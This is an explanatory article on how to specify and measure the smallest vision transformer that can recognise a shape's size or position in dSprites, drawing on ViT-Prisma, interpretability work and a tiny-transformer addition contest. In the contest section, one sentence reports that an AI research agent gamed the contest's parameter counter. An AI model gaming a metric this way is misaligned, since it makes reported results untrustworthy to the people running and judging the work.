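# Finding the smallest transformer that can recognise an object's size or position

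## The question and where it comes from

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that takes an image as a grid of square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. ViT-Prisma, created by the researcher Sonia Joseph, is an open-source library of tools for working out how such networks arrive at their answers. In early 2024, Joseph's README for the library, *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, listed small models that the project still planned to train. They included the "smallest possible model that can recognize size" and its counterpart for position, both listed under dSprites, a dataset of small black-and-white images that each show a single shape.

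Each entry is one line long, and Joseph did not say what accuracy would count as recognising or whether "smallest" refers to layers, weights or something else. In the list's heading, she asks for versions with one to four layers, with and without a component called the MLP. This suggests that she had depth in mind, though the heading fits the other models on the list better, since a smallest possible model cannot come in four depths.

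The list existed by 10 March 2024. The security company Safety, on its page *Vit-prisma*, gives that date for version 0.1.4 of the library, the release that includes this README. The two lines may be older. Joseph probably wrote them, since the notes for version 0.1.0, which Safety reproduces, credit her with every change labelled as a README update. They credit Yash Vadi, another contributor, with setting up the dSprites data.

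The project called its small models "mice". Biologists study mice partly because they are small, and Joseph wanted to use miniature transformers in the same way, to learn about larger ones. Some of the mice learned from photographs. Others, the "toy data mice", learned from synthetic images, where a researcher controls everything in the picture and can isolate one behaviour. By March 2024 Vadi had trained eight toy mice on dSprites to tell three shapes apart. They had one to four layers, and the one-layer models did badly. Even the smallest had eight attention heads in its single layer and used vectors of 512 numbers, according to Prisma's model card *dSprites-tiny-AttentionOnly*. If the heads divide those 512 dimensions among themselves in the usual way, the attention matrices alone hold about a million weights. Size and position were the obvious next tasks, and the new goal was to find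 the smallest possible model, which the work on shapes had not attempted.

Nobody on the project seems to have finished either item. By 20 September 2024, the to-do list and the word "mice" were gone from the README on GitHub, and Joseph listed only eight dSprites models there, all for shape. The README of 10 March 2025 lists the same eight, although Joseph still recommended small ViTs for isolating specific behaviours. Neither version gives a reason for the change. In November 2025, Prisma's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 372 models. None of the first ten is for size or position, but this is weak evidence because the other 362 might include some that are. The Python Package Index page for version 0.1.4 still showed both items that month, but only because a released package keeps its original README.

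The project's public list of research questions also omits the two items. Joseph published it on 13 March 2024, three days after that release, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a post that introduced the library and invited outsiders to work on about two dozen problems. Several are similar to the missing items. Joseph suggested looking for recurring circuits in the ViTs with one to four layers, and running dSprites images through a model to see whether it represents a shape's properties separately. She also asked how local information in the patches reaches the one token from which the model's answer is read, and whether anyone could give a "circuit-level breakdown" of that process. The smallest model that recognises position would be a good place to try this, because the local information there is just the shape's location.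 An undated Prisma roadmap also omits size and position, though it proposes a simplified version of CLEVR, a visual reasoning dataset.

Such a model would be useful because a person could look at all of it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field to which the library belongs, is the attempt to recover the algorithm inside a trained network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They started with language models of at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 had 96 layers, and found a type of attention head that they expected to matter, at least in part, in much larger models. A model that only has to report the size of a white shape might be smaller still, and the right answer for every image is known. One commenter under Joseph's post objected that mechanistic interpretability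 had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so extending it to images could hardly be "crucial". But the commenter thought it a reasonable bet for diversifying research, which is enough to justify a tiny model for size or position.

### One image on its way through the network

For example, a black image of 64 by 64 pixels with one white square on it can be divided into a 4 by 4 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. Each patch is a list of 256 pixel values. The model multiplies each list by the same learned matrix E to get a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. This step is called the linear embedding.

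Because all patches share the matrix, the vector holds no trace of where in the image its patch lay. The model therefore adds a position vector, which it has learned separately for each of the 16 places. Patch j enters the network as

xⱼ = E pⱼ + tⱼ

where pⱼ stands for the pixel values and tⱼ for the position vector. To see what tⱼ is for, leave it out and move the white square sideways by exactly one patch. The network now receives the same 16 vectors in another order, and nothing in the later steps depends on order, so its answer cannot change.

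The model adds one more vector to the 16, called the CLS token (for "class"). This vector is also learned in training, and because it starts out identical for every image, it contains nothing about the picture at first. The final answer comes from this token alone, so the rest of the network has to bring the information to it.

Attention does the bringing. An attention head has four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O. From each token's vector x it computes a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. Write qᵢ for the query of token i, kⱼ for the key of token j, and h for the number of dimensions that queries and keys have. The weight that token i places on token j is then

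Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √h) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √h)

with the sum running over all 17 tokens. This function is the softmax. (Elhage and colleagues write it without √h, which makes no difference to what a head can compute, since the matrix Q can absorb a constant.) The weights are positive and add up to one. The head uses them to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by O and adds the result to token i.

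If the CLS token's scores for all 17 tokens are equal, each token gets a weight of 1/17 and the CLS token receives a plain average. If one patch's score, after the division by √h, is 5 higher than the other 16, that patch gets a weight of exp(5) / (exp(5) + 16), or about 0.90, and the CLS token receives little else. The same head can therefore spread its attention over the whole image or pick out one patch, depending on how far apart the scores are.

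The MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows attention and is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to produce a larger set of units, typically four times the width, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. A model without MLPs is called attention-only.

Attention and an MLP make up one layer, and each adds its output to the existing vector. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. In their account, each part of the model reads from it and writes to it by a linear map, and what one part writes stays until another cancels it. A standard ViT also rescales the vectors before attention and before the MLP, an operation called layer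 normalisation. The Prisma team left this step out of its small photograph models for simplicity, according to the model card *ImageNet Results*.

The final matrix U, the readout, turns the CLS token's vector into one score per class. ImageNet, the usual photograph dataset, has 1,000 classes. A model that recognises size needs only one score for each size in its dataset, or a single number if the task is to estimate the size.

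With one layer, one head, no MLP and no layer normalisation, the whole model fits on a line:

scores = U (c + O Σⱼ aⱼ V xⱼ)

Here c is the starting vector of the CLS token and aⱼ is the weight it places on token j, itself included. Attention between patches drops out because its results never reach the readout. The CLS token's query, Qc, is also constant, because c is the same for every image. The score behind each aⱼ is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the patch's 256 pixels plus a fixed number for the patch's position. The entire rule for where this model attends fits in one 16 by 16 picture and 17 numbers. This holds at any width, even 512, and a second head would add only another picture and another 17 numbers. With a second layer, the rule no longer takes this form, because the CLS token then carries information about the image and its query varies between images.

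### What it takes to explain a circuit

A circuit is the set of model parts and connections between them that carries out a given computation. The parts can be attention heads, units in an MLP or directions in the residual stream. In the one-line model above, the circuit for size would consist of some or all of E, the position vectors, the head and U.

To explain a circuit, a researcher has to say which parts belong to it, what each part computes from its input, and how those computations combine to produce the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that what an attention head computes can be studied as two separate questions. Q and K determine which tokens the head takes information from, while V and O determine what information it takes and how it writes that information to its output. The explanation also has to predict what happens when the model is changed. If a head supposedly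 finds the shape, removing it should damage the answer in the predicted way, and removing parts outside the circuit should have little effect.

Finding one important part falls well short of this. Joseph gives an example in which she applied activation patching to a full-sized ViT, replacing a value inside the network and watching the output. The image contained both a cat and a dog. When she replaced what a single head in layer 11 had collected for the CLS token, the model's answer changed from tabby cat to Border collie. She still listed the full cat and dog circuit as an open problem, along with whether the head plays the same role in other images. Nobody had yet explained how the earlier layers produce the cat and dog information that this head picks up. A one-layer model has no earlier layers, so only the patch embedding comes before the head.

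### Where images differ from text

Most methods for this kind of work come from language models, and some need changes to work on a ViT. In a typical language model, each word can draw only on the words before it, so information flows one way. In a ViT, every patch can attend to every other patch, and Joseph notes that it can be unclear which way information is moving in a network of several layers. This problem doesn't arise in a single layer with a CLS readout, because the only movement between tokens that affects the output is from the patches to the CLS token.

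The lack of a vocabulary is harder to get around. A language model has a fixed list of possible tokens, so Elhage and colleagues can multiply out the weights of a one-layer model to get tables that a person can read, with a row and a column for every token. Images have no such list, and a patch of 16 by 16 black or white pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ forms. Only a tiny fraction of these occur in a synthetic dataset, so a researcher can list the patches the model will receive, but that list describes the dataset as much as the model.

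Anyone building a ViT must also choose how large to make the patches, a choice with no close parallel in text. Smaller patches usually give higher accuracy but need more computation, and changing the patch size normally means training again (*FlexiViT*, Beyer et al., 2023). Beyer and colleagues built a model that can work with several patch sizes, and going from few large patches to many small ones raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 84.4% to 86.1% and its time per image from 1.6 to 13 milliseconds. Patch size also affects how easy a model is to inspect. Joseph explains that the Prisma team trained one small ViT with patches 32 pixels wide because the attention maps of the models with 16-pixel patches were too large for the project's browser viewer.

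Choosing a patch size for the smallest possible model involves a trade-off. In the 64 by 64 image, going from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches shrinks the embedding matrix from 256 columns to 64 but raises the number of patches from 16 to 64. A single patch can also cover the whole image. The embedding then takes every pixel as input at once, and attention only has to copy one vector to the CLS token.

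## Choosing the images and the test of success

A program drew every image in *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) from a short list of settings. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, black and white with no noise, and shows a square, an ellipse or a heart. The shape has one of six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, supplies each setting both as a class and as a number, so nobody has to label the images.

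According to the example notebook in Google's *dSprites* (2017), the shapes never cross the edge of the frame, so a shape's area doesn't depend on its position. The notebook's positions span about half the frame in each direction, which makes one step roughly one pixel. Its list of rotations starts at 0 and ends at 2π, which is the same angle, so there are only 39 different rotations. This means 18,432 images should have an exact duplicate, although Matthey and colleagues chose the settings so that all images would differ.

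Every combination is equally common, so a model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer is right by chance one time in three for shape, one in six for size and one in 32 for either coordinate. It gets both coordinates right one time in 1,024.

Grouping the values into classes can change these odds. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, trained small MLPs, rather than transformers, to classify size, horizontal position and vertical position in dSprites images of hearts. The networks had about 100,000 weights, and the study was about how their internal representations change during training, not how small they could be. Each factor had four classes of equal width, but the six sizes don't divide evenly among them. Sizes 0.5 and 0.6 share the lowest class, and 0.9 and 1.0 share the highest. If all sizes are equally common, a model that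 always picks the lowest class is therefore right a third of the time, rather than a quarter.

### What counts as recognising

Joseph's two to-do items do not specify a label. "Position" could mean one of 32 columns and one of 32 rows, a pair of coordinates with some tolerance, or just left or right. With 16 columns on each side, guessing left or right succeeds half the time, and a model that passes this test may have learned very little about where the shape is. Researchers have used such terms loosely before. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) includes a dSprites "location" task with 16 classes. According to *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021), those classes cover only the horizontal coordinate, so a model can solve the task without any information about vertical position.

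A tolerance also raises the chance level. If an answer one column off still counts, a constant guess is right three times in 32, or about 9%. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses R² for numerical answers, which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers with the average scores 0.

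The other factors can vary or stay fixed. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) keeps every shape at the largest size and at rotation zero. If the position task did the same with a single shape, it would have only 1,024 images, one for each position, and a model could get them all right by memorising them. If size and rotation vary, the model must give the same answer for many different pictures, which is closer to what "recognise" ordinarily means.

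### Why counting white pixels nearly solves size

The six sizes range from 0.5 to 1.0 times full size in steps of 0.1. Area grows with the square of the scale, so a shape's six areas are 0.25, 0.36, 0.49, 0.64, 0.81 and 1.00 times its largest. Rotating a shape changes its pixel count only through rounding at the edges. Five thresholds on the number of white pixels should therefore be enough to tell the sizes of a single shape apart.

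The count can be misleading when comparing different shapes, because shapes drawn at the same scale do not have the same area. In an image from *dsprite counterfactual colored*, an annotated copy of dSprites on Hugging Face, a heart at scale 0.6 covers 82 white pixels. An ellipse at the same scale covers 105 in another dSprites image. Every number outside the table's 0.6 row is an estimate calculated from these two counts using the square rule.

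| Scale | Share of largest area | Heart (pixels) | Ellipse (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 57 | 73 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 82 (counted) | 105 (counted) |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 112 | 143 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 146 | 187 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 185 | 236 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 228 | 292 |

From size 0.6 upwards, an ellipse has nearly the same area as a heart one size larger. The ellipse at 0.7 should have about 143 pixels, and the heart at 0.8 about 146. If rounding makes the two shapes in each of the four such pairs have the same pixel count, no rule based on that count alone can give the right size for more than two thirds of the hearts and ellipses.

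de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, took a different view. They built a rule that sorts dSprites images into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half, and wrote that the counts fall naturally into six clusters, one for each scale. This should hold for one shape, but the two counts above make it doubtful for all three. They also found that shape had little influence on the rule's answers. However, they measured that influence through a learned description of the images, in which "scale" may partly stand for area.

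Using all three shapes therefore changes the size task, because a model has to work out the shape, at least implicitly, before it can interpret the area. Prisma's one-layer models did badly on shape. To use several shapes without this complication, a researcher could draw new images in which shapes of equal size have equal area. *DISCO* (2025) describes a home-made version of dSprites with full control over shape, scale and position, so drawing such images would not take much work.

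### Splitting the images

dSprites comes with no test set. TensorFlow puts all 737,280 images in one group, and anyone who trains on them has to decide which to hold back. The obvious method is to choose at random, but this gives a weak test because the images are so alike. Suppose a random 80% go into training. For a test image away from the edge of the range, there are four images that show the same shape moved by one step up, down, left or right. The probability that all four are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every test image thus has a training image that differs from it by a one-pixel shift.

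Rotation adds more near-copies. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and ten rotation steps in dSprites equal 92.3 degrees, so each square has a close match ten steps away. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) merges the rotation labels of such squares, and *DSReg* (2026) restricts rotation to a quarter turn because the full angle cannot be determined from a symmetric shape. This ambiguity does not affect size or position labels, but the near-copies make a random split even easier.

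*An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* (Liu, Lehman and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the split between training and test images can matter for position. In one experiment, a network received an image with a single white pixel and had to output its coordinates. One convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters over it, had an average error of less than half a pixel on a random split. The same design failed completely when the training images covered three quadrants and the test images covered the fourth. A much smaller network that received pixel coordinates as extra input passed both tests, so the task itself was not too hard.

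Schott and colleagues ran a broader test on dSprites and three other datasets, comparing random splits with three systematic ones. In a composition split, every value appears in training but some combinations don't. For instance, a model might train on small hearts and large squares, then be tested on large hearts and small squares. An interpolation split leaves values in the middle of the range out of training, and an extrapolation split leaves out those beyond a threshold. Across 17 methods and more than 2,000 models, performance generally fell sharply on the systematic splits. On the extrapolation split, models tended to predict values that had appeared in training. None of the architectures they list is a transformer, but there is no obvious reason to expect a tiny ViT to do better.

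For the smallest-model tasks, a composition split is the most useful. It leaves out a combination, such as small shapes in one part of the frame. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) similarly leaves squares with a horizontal position above 0.5 out of training. Leaving out a whole value only makes sense when the model outputs a number, because a classifier trained without size 0.8 won't learn to give that answer. A composition split is also a fairer test for a ViT than leaving a quadrant empty, because the position vectors for patches where no shape appeared have had little chance to become useful.

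Such a split also exposes a shortcut. If small shapes never appear at the top left during training, the model can learn that anything at the top left is large. It would then do well on the training images but badly on the held-out ones.

The dataset is finite, so a researcher can also run the finished model on every image. This gives the model's exact accuracy on dSprites and a complete list of its mistakes. This check does not replace the held-out test, because most of the images were in the training set.

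### Baselines

It helps to test much simpler methods before training a transformer. The simplest is to count the white pixels. If every object has the same shape, the count should predict size almost perfectly, and a transformer that matches it may only be adding up pixels. The count should predict position no better than chance, because moving an object within the frame doesn't change its area. If it does better, something is wrong with the data.

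A linear classifier is a stronger baseline. It scores each class with a weighted sum of the 4,096 pixels and picks the class with the highest score. The pixel count is such a sum with equal weights, so the classifier can also solve size for one shape. Changing the label from a class to a number makes little difference. The best-fitting straight line from the six relative areas to the six scales has an R² of 0.99. Its largest error is 0.024, less than half the step between sizes, so rounding to the nearest size always gives the right answer.

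For position, the choice between a class and a number matters much more. Let A be the number of white pixels and M the sum of their horizontal coordinates, so that M/A is the shape's centre of mass, x. Both A and M are weighted sums of pixels. A linear classifier can therefore give column k, with coordinate xₖ, the score

2xₖM − xₖ²A = A(x² − (x − xₖ)²)

This is highest for the column nearest to x, whatever the value of A, so in principle a linear classifier can identify the column of a square or an ellipse of any size. The heart, however, is lopsided, so its centre of mass need not coincide with its labelled position. As the heart turns, the difference could be enough to make the classifier pick a neighbouring column.

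If the answer has to be a number, a linear model fails to give position once size varies. A square at scale 1.0 consists of four squares at scale 0.5, so its weighted sum of pixels is the total of theirs. If the model places the small squares correctly, that total is about four times the sum for a small square at the same centre. The model therefore can't give both squares the same coordinate unless that coordinate equals its constant term.

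The task is still useful if a linear classifier passes, because the aim is a transformer that a person can explain completely, and an easy task helps with that. But a tiny transformer's success then shows less about attention. If the transformer succeeds where both baselines fail, as might happen for size with all three shapes, its nonlinear steps must contribute to its success.

### An example specification

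Any accuracy threshold is a convention, but a single overall figure is a poor one. With the duplicate rotation removed, there are 239,616 images of squares. A model with 99% accuracy can still get 2,396 of them wrong, enough to fail on every image at ten of the 1,024 positions. The specification below therefore also sets a minimum accuracy for each size, column and row. It uses squares because their centre of mass is also their centre, and it uses the same images and split for both tasks so that the results are comparable.

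| | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Squares at six sizes, 39 rotations and 1,024 places | The same |
| Answer | One of six sizes | One of 32 columns and one of 32 rows |
| Chance | 1 in 6 | 1 in 32 per coordinate, 1 in 1,024 for both |
| Held out from training | The three smallest sizes in the top left quarter of the places (29,952 images) | The same |
| Pass mark | 99% on the held-out images and 99% on all images | The same, with both coordinates correct |
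| Minimum within any size, column or row | 95% | 95% |
| Baselines | Pixel count and linear classifier, both expected to pass | Pixel count, expected at chance, and linear classifier, expected to pass |

A researcher also needs images for deciding when to stop training. A random tenth of the remaining 209,664 would do, as long as the held-out combinations are not used for this. Using all three shapes with the same specification makes the size task harder, but the researcher should then measure the best accuracy possible using pixel count alone and report it next to the transformer's.

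## Deciding what "smallest" measures

It can be unclear which of two models that pass these tests is smaller. Researchers usually compare the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's matrices and vectors. They could also compare layers, attention heads or width, count only the nonzero weights, or measure how many bits the weights take up or how many multiplications the model needs per image.

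These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. In 2026, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos ran a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. One entry has 36 parameters, two layers, six heads in total and a width of 5. Another has 50 parameters but only one layer, two heads and a width of 4. The contest ranked entries by parameter count, so the 36-parameter entry placed higher. Ranking by layers, heads or width would have put the 50-parameter entry first of the two.

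An attention layer of width d has 4d² weights, because the matrices Q, K, V and O are each d × d. That is 4 × 512 × 512 = 1,048,576 weights at width 512, the width of Prisma's smallest shape model, and 16 at width 2. Eight heads of 64 dimensions have as many weights as one head of 512, so giving Prisma's model a single 512-dimensional head would not have made it smaller by this measure.

A model can also have far more weights than it needs. The one-line model above, with one head, 16-pixel patches and six size classes, has 1,191,424 weights at width 512. If you multiply out its matrices, each patch contributes only seven numbers to the result: six class scores and one attention score. Each score is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels plus an offset for the patch's position. The CLS token adds seven more offsets, so the whole model reduces to 7 × 256 + 7 × 17 = 1,911 numbers. A width of 7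 would be enough for the same computation, because no token's vector has to carry more than those seven scores.

### What the attention count leaves out

At width 2, the 16 attention weights are a small part of the total. With a 64 by 64 image in 16 patches, the patch embedding has 2 × 256 = 512 weights, the position vectors have 32, the CLS token has 2 and the readout for six sizes has 12. Including the attention weights, the total is 574 without bias terms. Recognising position takes 64 scores, one for each column and row, which raises the readout to 128 weights and the total to 690.

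The table gives the size model's figures at other patch sizes. Both totals include the 30 weights of the CLS token, attention and readout. The last column assumes that every token attends to every other.

| Patch width (pixels) | Patches | Embedding weights | Position weights | Total | Total if position vectors are free | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 8,192 | 2 | 8,224 | 8,222 | 8,252 |
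| 32 | 4 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,086 | 2,078 | 8,384 |
| 16 | 16 | 512 | 32 | 574 | 542 | 9,632 |
| 8 | 64 | 128 | 128 | 286 | 158 | 26,144 |
| 4 | 256 | 32 | 512 | 574 | 62 | 276,512 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 2 | 8,192 | 8,224 | 32 | 67,215,392 |

The total is lowest with 8-pixel patches. Each extra pixel in a patch adds two embedding weights, and each extra patch adds two position weights, so the total is smallest when the number of pixels in a patch equals the number of patches in the image. This holds at any width.

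However, this depends on what counts as a parameter. Many transformers use fixed position vectors, made from sines and cosines, instead of learned ones. If those don't count, one-pixel patches give the smallest model, with 32 weights. A designer could also make each position vector by adding a vector for the row to a vector for the column. The model with 8-pixel patches would then need 16 such vectors instead of 64, for a total of 190 weights. With 4-pixel patches, the total would be 126.

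The single large patch is smallest when measured by computation. One-pixel patches need 67 million multiplications, nearly all of them for attention between patches. In a one-layer model that attention never reaches the readout, and a program that skipped it would need only about 57,000. Computation per image therefore depends partly on how the program is written. Entrants in an image-restoration contest ran into a similar problem. SimonLarsen (2025), in *NTIRE 2025 Efficient Burst HDR and Restoration Forum*, complained that automatic tools for counting operations were very imprecise and invited cheating. The organisers kept their tool, saying that they also limited the number of parameters.

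Patch size can even make attention unnecessary. With one 64-pixel patch, the model has just two tokens, the CLS token and the image. If Q is zero, each gets a weight of one half, and the output is

scores = U (c + ½ O V (c + E p + t))

where p stands for all 4,096 pixels and t for the single position vector. This is the linear classifier that served as a baseline, with a constant added for each class. A nonzero Q only lets the balance between the two tokens vary with the image. A linear classifier should pass both tasks on squares, so this transformer, if it is wide enough, should too. With one layer, one head and the lowest computation in the table, it would look like an excellent candidate for the smallest model, but it would tell nobody how attention finds a shape. Only its weight count is high, and that is because the embedding has to cover the whole image.

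### The contest to add two 10-digit numbers

Most of these counting problems arose within weeks in AdderBoard, the addition contest. Papailiopoulos first used the same prompt to ask two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for the smallest transformer each could train to add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. He then invited other people to do better and kept two rankings. In the "trained" ranking, the weights must come from a general learning algorithm that would work on other problems too. In the "hand-coded" ranking, the entrant sets the weights directly, which proves that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find those weights.

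Papailiopoulos requires the model to have at least one self-attention layer and to produce the answer one digit at a time, with each new digit fed back in as input. The surrounding code may not do any of the arithmetic, for example by looping over the digits or keeping the carry in a variable. His test is whether the same code could do a different task with different weights. Entrants can change nearly everything else, including the order of the digits.

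The attention rule excludes some very small solutions. Ziming Liu guessed in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (February 2026) that a recurrent network, which passes a state from each step to the next, could probably add with fewer than 10 parameters. It would need little more than one neuron for the current digit and one for the carry. Liu trained a 181-parameter network that he called "transformer-like", but it used short convolutions instead of attention, so it isn't a transformer under the contest's rules.

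Papailiopoulos counts each distinct parameter once, even if the model uses it in several places. He counts learned position vectors but not fixed ones, following the original transformer paper.

To qualify, a model must get at least 99% of 10,000 random additions right. The checking program also runs ten edge cases, such as the longest chains of carries. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs of numbers, too many to test them all, whereas a researcher can test a model on every image in dSprites. The 99% threshold can be exploited. Liu described a construction that fails only when there are three carries in a row. He estimated that it would still score 99.5%, and admitted that this was "somewhat hacking" the target.

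On 28 February, ks2048 (2026), in the Hacker News discussion *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, gave the records as 36 parameters for a hand-set model and 311 for a trained one. By mid-April, the contest's own tables listed records of 10 and 62, both with 100% accuracy. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, describes a 57-parameter trained model that is not in those tables, although his earlier 67-parameter model is.

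In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a model with five parameters. An AI research agent designed it from the rules in eight minutes for $1.05, and the model passed all 10,010 checks. Its two heads rely on a fixed position code that repeats every 11 places, which the rules don't count towards the total. Ganesan gives the previous best as 10 on a strict reading and 6 on a disputed one. In its next session on the problem, the agent gamed the parameter counter.

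#### One adder, six sizes

The 36-parameter model from February shows how much a parameter count can vary. Alex Litzenberger set its weights himself, as he describes in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* (2026). The model uses ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. He chose the slope so that each step of distance divides the attention weight by ten, which weights the digits by their place value. The model keeps track of the part of the sum it has yet to write, compares it with the ten candidate digits, and outputs the digit with the smallest error.

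Litzenberger thinks that zeros shouldn't count as parameters and doubts that identity matrices, which copy their input unchanged, should either. He gave several totals for the model and its variants. The last figure in the table comes from his code, *TinyAdder*, where he concedes that this version stretches the rules.

| What counts | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Every weight that isn't zero | 95 |
| The same, without identity mappings | 36 |
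| Variant that reuses part of the digit embedding | 28 |
| Variant that combines two position schemes | about 22 |
| The same, without embedding weights | about 12 |
| Variant that counts each distinct value once and generates number sequences for free | 9 |

None of these counts includes the zeros. ks2048 noted that the embedding is a table of 14 rows and 5 columns, and suggested that all 70 entries could be called parameters, even if a person had filled them in by a simple rule. Litzenberger replied that most are zero, and that a sparse matrix with 14 numbers would do the same job. Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice matters for comparisons with trained models, whose weights rarely end up at exactly zero unless the training method pushes them there.

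Fixed numbers are another source of disagreement. A rival contest by the investment firm Paradigm has the same task but a stricter count. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, it includes frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, and counts shared weights once. Zarechnev's total of 57 leaves out ten frozen values: four that define a spiral of position vectors and six zeros for the positions of special tokens. If the code stores those ten, Paradigm's rule would give 67, and more if it stores the finished position vectors. Neither contest would charge him for weight sharing, although one block of ten weights in his model does three separate jobs. (Paradigm's accuracy rule has a wrinkle too. It asks for 99% but sets the threshold at 9,900 of 10,010 problems, which is 98.9%.)

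A model's size in bits depends on numerical precision as well as the number of parameters. Litzenberger's model holds the sum in a single activation, which needs at least 11 decimal digits of precision. The usual 32-bit numbers have about seven, so he used 64-bit ones. His 36 parameters take up 2,304 bits, while Zarechnev's 57 take up 1,824 if they are 32-bit numbers. Zarechnev's trained model is then the smaller of the two. But this comparison is rough, because many hand-set weights have simple values such as 1 or −1, which a good compression scheme could store in a bit or two.

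A limit on the whole file would prevent most of these tricks, since a formula that generates "free" numbers takes up space in the code. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a language-model contest that limited the weights and training code to a combined 16 MB. This works for models of several megabytes, but a vision transformer with 286 weights needs only 1,144 bytes to store them at 32 bits each. The program that trains it would almost certainly be longer, so ranking such files by size would mostly reward concise programming.

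### What a person can set and what training can find

The contest's two rankings correspond to two minimums. The expressible minimum is the smallest model that can solve the task with some setting of its weights. The trainable minimum is the smallest model that a stated training procedure brings to the required accuracy with a stated reliability. For the same family of models and the same way of counting size, the expressible minimum can't be larger than the trainable one, because a successfully trained model already has weights that solve the task.

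A hand-built model doesn't show that training will work at the same size. Litzenberger doubted that a transformer could feasibly learn his solution. Its output scores are so large that they would probably make training unstable, and it needs 64-bit numbers, which hardly anyone uses for training. When ks2048 asked whether anyone had tried training that architecture from random weights, Litzenberger answered that the need for such precision suggested gradient descent would struggle to find the solution.

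A failed training run also doesn't show that no suitable weights exist. Zarechnev found that with one hidden unit in the MLP, instead of two, his model got only 60% of the individual digits right, and he concluded that detecting carries "genuinely requires" two. He may be right, but his training procedure may also have missed a solution that uses one. Ruling out every setting of the weights takes a proof, which the contest didn't require, so its records are the smallest models anyone has found so far. The hand-set record of 36 in February, for example, had been beaten by April.

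Estimates of how many extra parameters a trained model needs also depend on which hand-set model it is compared with. Zarechnev put the minimum for hand-set models at 36 to 40 parameters and calculated that his trained model was only 1.43 times as large. But it is 5.7 times as large as the 10-parameter entry and 11.4 times as large as Ganesan's five-parameter model. These ratios don't isolate the effect of training, because the models have different architectures. Isolating it would require finding the smallest hand-set model and the smallest trained model within one architecture.

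The smallest model that can be trained also depends on the training procedure. At 75 parameters, about one in ten of Zarechnev's seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random start) led to a working model. He then filled the early part of training with additions that have many carries and phased them out on a fixed schedule. With this change, three out of three seeds worked at 74 parameters. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, since a procedure that works half the time would succeed on three seeds in a row one time in eight. *MicroAdder*, written under his GitHub name, evindor, lists three successful seeds for the 74-parameter model but only one each for the models with 67 and 57. The single success at 57 parameters shows that training can work at that size, but not how often it does.

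Smaller models aren't always harder to train. Zarechnev tried sharing one set of normalisation weights across the whole model, which failed at width 6 but worked at width 5. A search that stops at the first failure could therefore miss a smaller model that works.

### A definition with no blanks

If the candidate models differ only in width, the narrowest one that passes is the smallest by all of these measures, because a narrower model has fewer weights, takes fewer bits at a given precision and needs fewer multiplications. Suppose every candidate has one layer, one head as wide as the model, 8-pixel patches, a learned vector for each patch position, and no MLP, layer normalisation, bias terms or shared weights beyond the patch embedding. At width d, the size model then has 4d² + 135d weights, and the position model, with its 64 outputs, has 4d² + 193d.

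Perhaps no model in this family passes. At least for the expressible minimum, widening the model beyond 65 can't help, because the argument that gave a width of 7 for six size classes shows that 65 is enough for the 64 position scores. If every width up to 65 fails, the family needs more components. A reasonable order is to add a second head, then an MLP, then a second layer, and to look for the smallest width again after each addition.

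| | Expressible minimum | Trainable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Total weights, including zeros and fixed values | The same |
| Family | One layer, one head, 8-pixel patches, no MLP, growing only if every width fails | The same |
| Precision | 32-bit numbers | The same |
| Images | Squares in dSprites, with the split specified above | The same |
| Accuracy | 99% on the held-out images and on all images, with at least 95% for every size, column and row | The same |
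| Source of the weights | Any, including a person | Random start, then at most 100,000 steps of 256 images with Adam, a standard training algorithm |
| Reliability | One working set of weights | At least 9 of 10 seeds, chosen after the procedure is final |

A training procedure that works half the time would pass the nine-in-ten test only about 1% of the time. For the trainable minimum, widths above 7 and 65 are also worth trying, because the extra dimensions may make a solution easier to find even though they don't increase what the model can express.

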